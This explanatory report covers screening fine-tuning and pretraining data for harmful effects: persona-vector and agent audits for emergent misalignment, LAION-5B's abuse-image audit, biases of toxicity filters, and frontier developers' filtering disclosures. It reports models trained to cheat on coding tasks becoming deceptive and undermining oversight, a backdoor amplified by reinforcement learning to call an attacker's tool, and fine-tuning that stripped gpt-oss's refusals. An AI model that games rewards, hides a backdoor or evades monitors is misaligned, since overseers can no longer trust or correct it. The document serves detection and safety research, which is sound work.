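Another approach uses the model itself to judge the data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes one way to calculate it for deception. Researchers have a model answer questions in the roles of deceptive and honest characters, average its internal activity for each group, and subtract:

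v = average activity in deceptive roles − average activity in honest roles

They can then run any text through the model and measure how far its activity, h, points in that direction:

score = (h · v) / |v|

To screen a dataset, a developer would calculate this score for every example. If the average is well above the average for the model's ordinary answers, training on the data may make the model more deceptive. The method can detect a tendency too weak to notice in any single example, but the developer has to choose which traits to measure in advance.

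*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how models moved along seven trait directions during training. Its detector missed 1.8% of dangerous cases. When the researchers replaced the seven traits with unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. False alarms are a concern because harmless training could also move a model far along the seven directions.

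Internal activity can also reveal a problem before behaviour does. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature linked to morally questionable characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards.

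These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a fine-tuning service has and its customers usually don't. A service can also compare the model before and after training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activity even on unrelated text, and how researchers can use the difference to work out what the training was about.

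### Testing the finished model

Some effects become visible only after training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that harmless-looking data can have unintended side effects, so the developer has no specific behaviour to search for in it.

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, to look for such problems. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to patterns it found in the data. It then gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless models.

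| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

More tools did not always help. An agent that could question the models as well as read the data detected 20.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly less than with the data alone. Adding a test helped much more at that rate, especially the adapted one. These figures are uncertain because the harmless models received only 100 audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single audit. With all tools, detection fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed. Combining ten audits gave steadier results. With no false alarms, an agent that reviewed ten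 audit reports detected 49.4%, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. The audits in this comparison used only the data and questions to the models.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden for a large service. If 20 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, the agent would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. A person could review all 111, but nine harmful models would still get through. Some of the false alarms in the experiment were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning on a language with little training data had made one model occasionally comply with harmful requests. The agent was worst at detecting a model that had learned misalignment subliminally, from numbers.

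### Choosing tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the developer has to check the tasks and the scoring as well as any text. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned in several subjects, although it received only scores and read no examples of bad advice during this training.

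Faulty tasks can have a similar effect by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, though not broadly malicious. Developers therefore have reason to look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and to fix or remove them.

Sound tasks and rewards may not make reinforcement learning safe if the model already has a hidden flaw. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to contain a backdoor that made them consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. The backdoor worked at most 0.2% of the time at first. After reinforcement learning with unaltered tasks and rewards, it worked 40–98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13–30% of the time on new ones. The attacker could make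 the tool always return correct answers, so consulting it earned higher scores than the model's own attempts. Ordinary safety classifiers did not flag this behaviour. Language models that Zhang used as auditors had a precision of only 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

Little published evidence shows how well developers check these tasks in practice. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview evaluates the company's reinforcement learning environments and describes how it monitors training data. Anthropic also had testers try to defeat the monitoring, but later clarified that they had tested one key component rather than the full system.

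## Surveys of web datasets: what filters miss and what they wrongly remove

To learn what is in the datasets that developers use, researchers audit finished datasets. They search a dataset for material that a filter should have caught, or compare it with an unfiltered version to see what the filter removed. Training experiments, which change a dataset and measure the effect on a model, don't show what developers' datasets contain. An audit needs no training, so it can cover a full-sized dataset with billions of entries.

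An audit of a dataset can't show how its text affects a model trained on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined paragraphs from the web dataset C4. In those that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab", and a model pretrained on C4 showed a similar bias. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the text caused the model's bias. Proving that would require training a second model on altered text.

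### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an open dataset of more than 5 billion links to web images, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION filtered it for illegal material before publishing it, and developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported that the dataset still contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

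Researchers may not legally search for such images, so Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had to find them without looking at them. Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023):

1. The team took images that LAION's own classifier had rated as most likely to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. It submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images and close copies of them.
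2. It sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could examine them and rule out false alarms.
3. It searched the dataset for images with similar content to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. It ran images that PhotoDNA had not flagged through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. The Canadian centre checked the top results.
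5. It compared exact digital fingerprints (hashes) in the dataset with a list of known abuse images from a US child-protection body.

The count is probably too low because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and those images may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

LAION's filter relied on a machine-learning system that compared images with keywords. Thiel gives "underaged" as an example of a poor keyword, because it is a legal concept that such a system doesn't learn. LAION's separate classifier for unsafe images did better, giving most of the abuse images a score above 90%. But LAION left high-scoring images in the dataset with their scores attached, and developers trained the first models on them anyway. A stricter threshold would have removed most of the abuse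 images that Thiel's team found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It compared the hashes of its images with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). If it had removed only those links, anyone could have compiled a list of links to abuse images by comparing the old and new versions. To make the illegal links hard to pick out, LAION also removed a large number of other suspicious links. One version lacks 65 million of the original links and a stricter one lacks 176 million.

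LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links. Many of the matching links were probably dead, which supports LAION's view. But the figure covers only images that LAION's partners already knew about, and the hashes LAION used change completely if someone resizes or crops an image. The dataset could still contain altered copies and images unknown to the partners.

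LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that developers obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations. Developers who filter hazardous text don't seem to have a comparable list, and one would be less useful to them because the same instructions can be worded differently.

The audit also didn't establish how much the abuse images had affected the models. Thiel accepts in the report that a model can combine what it learns from adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, so removing the illegal images might not stop it from producing new ones. Reissuing the dataset also didn't change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel wanted developers to withdraw the affected models, and that the company Runway had just taken down an older version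 of Stable Diffusion.

Thiel suspects that closed datasets have similar problems. His team could check LAION-5B only because it was public.

### Hateful and hazardous text

Auditors of text datasets have no list of known examples and must rely on classifiers. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven common filters to English web pages collected in August 2024. Three were toxicity classifiers, and they disagreed so widely that a developer's choice of classifier also determines what counts as harmful. One flagged 459 sentences, another 2,155 and the third 2,649. The second flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the third flagged.

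Two of the other filters selected for quality by favouring text that resembled either Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Removing the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged sentences than either filter did.

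C4 still contains toxic text despite its blocklist of obscenities. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, report that 0.6% of its documents, about 2 million, score at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 at the same cut-off, perhaps because they scored long documents differently, so such percentages depend as much on the scoring method as on the data.

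Writers also get around blocklists by misspelling words or replacing letters with asterisks. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 documents that a classifier had linked to that dialect. The speakers judged 28.9% of the documents that had passed the blocklist inappropriate for a language model to generate, often because of such spellings. They rarely agreed on which documents were inappropriate, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

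None of these audits counts text about CBRN weapons. The closest figures are the shares of documents that blocklists flagged in filtering experiments, but many of those documents were harmless. A proper count would require experts to read a large sample, and publishing the locations of the hazardous documents would create the same problem LAION faced with its links.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

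Auditors need the text that a filter discarded in order to measure wrongful removal. Dodge and colleagues had this text because they published versions of C4 with and without blocklist filtering. The blocklist was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), because the discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. A rule that rejects a page for a single word is more likely to remove long documents, even if most of their text is harmless.

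Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

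The most widely quoted result is about dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect of English.

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Later work casts doubt on the exact figures. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check the same classifier's labels. The speakers found features of African American English in only 45% of the documents that the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to be in that dialect, and in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the latter contained lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true removal rate for African American English could therefore be higher or lower than 42%. But the blocklist did reduce every grammatical feature of the dialect that the study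 measured, which supports the general finding.

### From missing text to weaker models

Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to perform badly on writing by and about minorities. Two other groups tested this in the same year.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for making GPT-2's output less toxic. One fine-tuned the model on inoffensive text, and the others steered or selected its output. They measured perplexity (prediction error) on inoffensive tweets. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

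Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the toxicity data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 with the more toxic documents removed, keeping between 22% and 85% of the dataset. They also tested controls on the models' output. Reducing toxicity made the models worse at handling both text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong measures against toxicity, human readers often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that Perspective API still gave some outputs, so further filtering to lower the scores may bring little real improvement.

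### Does the pattern persist?

Newer pipelines rely more on quality classifiers than on lists of rude words. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that this kind of selection expresses language ideologies, or beliefs about which ways of writing have value.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English. They also estimated how common African American English is in 12 public datasets. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a share about 33 times smaller, even though FineWeb-Edu has no list of banned words.

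Filters are only part of the reason web datasets represent African American English poorly. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online. At least 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier linked to African American English overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. A less strict filter would therefore keep more of the dialect but still give a model a distorted picture of how people speak it.

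Stranisci and Hardmeier searched for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of obscenities | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
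| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women less visible. For three of the five harm filters, the difference between women and men is large in relative terms, but the losses are small. Perspective API shows hardly any difference. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. The table shows no consistent disadvantage for post-colonial people.

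Some of the loss may also be intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women. The study counts only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it provides little evidence about how the filters treat text about ordinary people.

### Languages other than English

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. Dodge and colleagues warn that their analyses may not carry over to other languages, and that language identification software works much better for English. This matters because pipelines usually identify language early. C4's developers discarded every page that their software rated less than 99% likely to be English.

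Even identifying a text's language can require human checks. Dodge and colleagues describe an audit by Isaac Caswell and others, who recruited 51 volunteers speaking 70 languages to judge whether five multilingual datasets contained the languages on their labels. Classifiers can also confuse related varieties. The one that Deas and colleagues used to find African American English also picked out a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

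English from outside the United States is also scarce in C4. In a sample of its web addresses, 51.3% pointed to servers in the United States. India, the Philippines and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers, but for every 1,000 addresses on US servers, the sample had 34 on servers in India, 1 in the Philippines and fewer than 1 in Nigeria. These counts exaggerate the imbalance because many websites use servers abroad.

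Weak coverage of other languages could make hazard filters less safe as well as unfair. A blocklist of English laboratory terms would miss many of the same instructions in another language, and a multilingual model might learn from those instructions and answer in English. Lowering the threshold to compensate would remove more harmless text from languages that already have little. Hash lists avoid this problem for images. Of the 1,129 matches that LAION found with the Canadian centre's list, 670 were outside the English part of the dataset.

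### The censorship objection

The losses above were mostly accidental, but someone could use the same tools to remove facts or opinions on purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that methods for making AI safe can serve the aims of whoever decides what they target. For example, a keyword filter can remove mentions of a historical event from the training data, and a good classifier can remove a viewpoint.

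Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, and a censor has cheaper options, such as giving a finished model hidden instructions. But filtering is harder to undo, and that would be as useful to a censor as it is to a developer who wants to keep weapons knowledge out of a model.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove politically "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has also worked on a dataset of approved text for training.

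They add that such filtering can affect models whose developers never chose it. Western models give censored answers on some topics when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. This is evidence that censored sources can affect a model, but it doesn't show what happens when developers reuse a dataset that someone else has filtered for safety. C4 is a closer example, because some of the later datasets that Deas and colleagues examined include it. Those datasets inherit the gaps left by C4's blocklist unless other sources fill them.

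One reply is that developers can reduce the risk by choosing narrow targets, documenting them and letting outsiders audit the results. Ball and Hackemann, who do not want safety research to stop, also recommend giving independent auditors access to data and methods. A narrow target makes abuse easier to spot. If a developer claims to remove only methods for making viruses more dangerous, and an auditor finds news reports about a protest among the removed documents, that is clear evidence of a problem.

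But the auditor has to see those documents. The developer can't publish them if some are hazardous, so the public would have to trust a small group of auditors. The reply also doesn't settle who chooses the target, or what stops a government from widening it in the name of national security. It offers little protection when the government is the censor, or when a developer is beyond the reach of the law.

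Ball and Hackemann therefore want tests that anyone can run on a finished model to detect missing information. Existing tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship. Deliberate gaps may also be harder to recognise than refusals, because a model trained without any text about an event may simply seem badly informed.

Documenting a filter doesn't prevent mistakes. C4's blocklist was public and had a fairly narrow purpose, but developers had already trained large models on the dataset by the time Dodge and colleagues showed that the blocklist excluded medical, legal and minority writing. To prevent such losses, auditors would have to examine the removed text before training begins.

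## What frontier developers disclose

Outsiders depend on developers' own documents to learn which filters the companies use on the models they release. A company may state that it filters its data without giving evidence that the filter works. It may also publish a filtering experiment on a research model, but that doesn't show how it trains its products. Companies rarely measure what filtering did to a model they released. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote on EleutherAI's blog that no provider had described its filtering method, the amount of data it removed and the effect on the model's capabilities. OpenAI came closest that month with its two open-weight gpt-oss models.

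### How OpenAI filtered gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, and its gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both on trillions of tokens of text, mainly about science, code and general knowledge.

OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024. OpenAI doesn't explain in the model card how the filters work or how much content they removed.

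OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also downsampled several biology-related datasets to about half their size. This probably had a different effect from the CBRN filter, which targets hazardous text, because downsampling a whole dataset also reduces the harmless biology in it.

Reusing a filter saves work, but an open-weight model may need a lower threshold for removing content than a hosted one, because the developer can't screen the model's answers after release. OpenAI has not said whether it changed the threshold for gpt-oss.

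### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's main test before the release examined what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to fine-tune the model as this attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

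To remove gpt-oss's refusals, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost nothing and kept its other abilities. To improve its biology skills, OpenAI trained it to answer questions using a web browser. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, some internal datasets, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

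On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

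Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's lead.

A simple test of a released model can be misleading, because the model may refuse to answer questions it has the knowledge to answer. On a set of biology questions that call for long written answers, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts.

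Wallace and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning with questions and tasks. They didn't test further training on the kind of text the filter removed, which is the most important attack to test against a filter, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could restore whatever OpenAI removed.

### Did the filtering make a difference?

Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of the smaller biology datasets by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The researchers first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same mixture of data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

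OpenAI's researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gains in safety. They also saw a possible benefit in that an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding biology data back, since halving it hurt performance so little.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar objection when the models came out. He found no biology task on which gpt-oss seemed much weaker than expected, even a virology troubleshooting test on which a good filter should have lowered the score considerably. His best guess was that the filtering had very little effect, though he put the chance of a large effect at about 40%.

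Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to draw strong conclusions. It had not said how much effort it put into the filter, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the method was. O'Brien was pleased that OpenAI counted filtering among its safeguards, and thought a company could share far more without revealing trade secrets. He later acknowledged in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that OpenAI's negative result was hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and from Anthropic.

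The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison with o4-mini mainly tests downsampling. Wallace and colleagues say that o4-mini did not have the same reduction in biology data, but they don't say whether its training data went through the CBRN filters. If it did, the comparison does not test those filters.

Halving a dataset is also a milder intervention than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every hazardous document they could find. Suppose a fact appears in five documents and the developer discards each document with a probability of one half. The chance of losing all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so the model will usually still see the fact. And if OpenAI downsampled by repeating documents fewer times, the model may not have lost any facts.

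The tests also differed. Most filtering experiments on hazardous biology use WMDP, which tests knowledge of specific facts. Wallace and colleagues had used WMDP for training, and their tests focused more on planning and solving laboratory problems, where general reasoning may make up for missing facts. Only a comparison with a second gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data would isolate the effect of filtering, and OpenAI has not published one.

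Useful knowledge also seems to have survived. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3 and clearly better than GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations. The published results fit either an accurate filter or one that removed hardly anything, since both would leave medical knowledge intact.

### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

A more direct statement against filtering came from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. In a 2026 post on X, Wei explained that the company had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He acknowledged that filtering would hold up against jailbreaks and stolen weights, but gave several reasons for rejecting it:

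- Removing only text directly related to weapons had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities in those fields.
- Broader filtering had mixed results. Doing better would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists.
- Models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they remember from training matters less.

People have since quoted Wei's remark that filtering "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". In the original post, the remark is in brackets after the point about tools and refers to an attempt to filter that kind of data as well, so it is a narrower claim than it seems when quoted alone, though his overall verdict was also negative. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen requests and answers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

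Wei gave no figures. O'Brien asked in response how elaborate the filter was, how much useful knowledge the model lost, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, adding general biology documents prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

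In Anthropic's published experiment, Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, which was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. Wei could reasonably call that small, so the experiment contradicts Wei less than the 33% figure suggests. Neither source shows what the same filter would do to a full-sized Claude model.

Wei's argument about tools is most persuasive for hosted models. If a model can find a dangerous paper online, the company has to monitor what it does with the paper, and a good monitor would also catch dangerous answers the model gives from memory. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models because the person running one can switch off the monitor, although the model can still read whatever its user finds. Wei was also open to filtering other kinds of text, such as research papers on how to control AI systems, which have few other uses.

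Anthropic's later *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and presents GRAM, the method that uses removable modules, as a possible alternative. The company says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Neither GRAM nor the filtering experiment necessarily reflects how Anthropic trains Claude.

### What companies say about newer models

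More recent documents cover more topics but give less detail about hazardous knowledge than OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. Anthropic's system cards describe its data cleaning in a few words, such as "deduplication and classification". EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds detail about where the data came from. The text totals more than 10 trillion tokens, which is the highest range on the form, so the actual total could be much larger. It comes from public datasets, Anthropic's own web crawler, licensed and private collections, printed texts, and users who allowed the company to train on their chats. Anthropic also used synthetic data, some of it from models the company has not put on the market.

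Hazardous text could enter the training data through any of these sources. For example, a conversation in which a user jailbroke a model might contain a dangerous answer. But Anthropic describes its removal of illegal content only as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It entered "Not applicable" in the form's optional space for other information about data processing.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives slightly more detail about methods. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, but does not say which of these it used. It also mentions filtering for "safety" several times without defining the term. The summary covers later releases in the same model lifecycle, which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra.

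| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content to remove | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Illegal content | Illegal content, some personal information and content that fails "safety" filters |
| Method | CBRN filters from GPT-4o, and less biology data | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | May include keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |
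| Amount removed | About half of several biology datasets; not stated for the CBRN filters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effect on the model | No visible loss in biology compared with o4-mini | Not stated | Not stated |

The first column is based on the model card and the study by Wallace and colleagues, and the other two are based on the EU summaries. The columns differ partly because companies use the EU form to describe how they remove illegal content. Most papers on dangerous viruses are legal to publish, so a company can complete the form fully without mentioning them. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore filter hazardous science without saying so in their summaries, which are poor evidence either way.

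OpenAI is more specific about filtering for copyright than for weapons. It names a US government list of piracy markets that it uses when deciding which websites to exclude. A company can evidently name one of the lists behind a filter without revealing the rest of its data.

The short section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names only one target of filtering, personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that improvements to Astra's alignment extend to the composition of its pretraining data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also changed how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data, or whether removing text contributed.

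Companies now put more emphasis on testing the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on data and training, while the biological evaluations alone fill three. Such tests may matter more to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, but they don't show whether a low score reflects missing knowledge, which is what matters if someone steals the weights.

### What open-weight developers say

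Reflection AI, whose Beam model has 501 billion parameters and open weights, discloses more about its data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* traces the web text through each stage of deduplication and quality filtering. It names the categories of harm that concern the company and gives separate evaluations for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also says that filters for individual harms are still to come.

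That admission is more informative than a general assurance that the data is safe. It also suggests that Beam relies heavily on training after pretraining to protect against requests for weapons knowledge. Averaged across categories of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures describe the model as released. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with further training, and someone with Beam's weights could presumably do the same.

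Chinese open-weight developers also report some filtering, such as the classifier for "sensitive" content used for JoyAI-LLM Flash. "Sensitive" could refer to pornography, weapons or politics, so the filter may not be only for safety. Filtering for "safety" is similarly unclear when a company doesn't define the term.

### Reasons for secrecy

Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Both reasons are plausible. A good data mixture is expensive to develop and easy to imitate once someone describes it. A company that explains exactly what it removed from a collection of books or papers also confirms that it had the collection.

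Safety is another reason to withhold information about filters. A detailed blocklist could point people towards hazardous material, and someone who knew a classifier's weaknesses could write text to get past it. These risks justify withholding the blocklist and perhaps some examples, but they are a weaker reason to withhold the percentage of tokens removed, the filter's recall on an expert-labelled sample, or the general subjects it covers.

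The compute required is a weak excuse for not measuring the filter's effect. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 for each of their models. Training two models like these, one with OpenAI's filter and one without, would have taken about 1.5% as much chip time as gpt-oss-120b. The result might not apply exactly to the larger model, but it would show whether the filter worked at all. Biderman thinks the companies have the resources to filter their data, but added, "who knows if they do it".

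### What outsiders cannot check

Without these details, outsiders can't tell how accurate a filter is, what harmless text it discards, or whether it covers annealing data and hazardous text in languages other than English. A company could carefully filter 99% of its data and still let the model learn the hazardous material from the unfiltered 1%.

Open weights only partly help outsiders check filtering. Anyone can test gpt-oss on biology, remove its refusals and measure how fast it learns from a set of virology papers. Unusually fast learning would suggest that the model already had some of the knowledge. But testers have no version trained on unfiltered data for comparison, a problem that also affects tests of the genome model Evo 2.

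Hosted models are even harder to examine. If Claude or GPT-6 Astra doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate classifier may have blocked the answer. Only the company can switch off the other safeguards to find out which, though it could give an independent auditor access to do so without publishing the data. To measure the filter's effect, the auditor would also need a comparison model trained on unfiltered data.

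## What the UK government's guidance and later rules ask for

In October 2023, the UK government suggested in voluntary guidance that developers let outsiders inspect their training data. Such inspections would answer many of the open questions about a developer's filter. EU and US rules have since required developers to disclose more about their data, but none of the main rules specifically requires them to filter out knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

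### A voluntary list from 2023

In September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's web page for the policies also lists a seventh, Inflection.

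On the same day, the UK government published its own list of good practices. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine, from testing models to protecting their weights. The government calls it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and says it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023. The government added controls on training data, which were not among those six, as a further suggestion.

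### From collecting data to outside inspection

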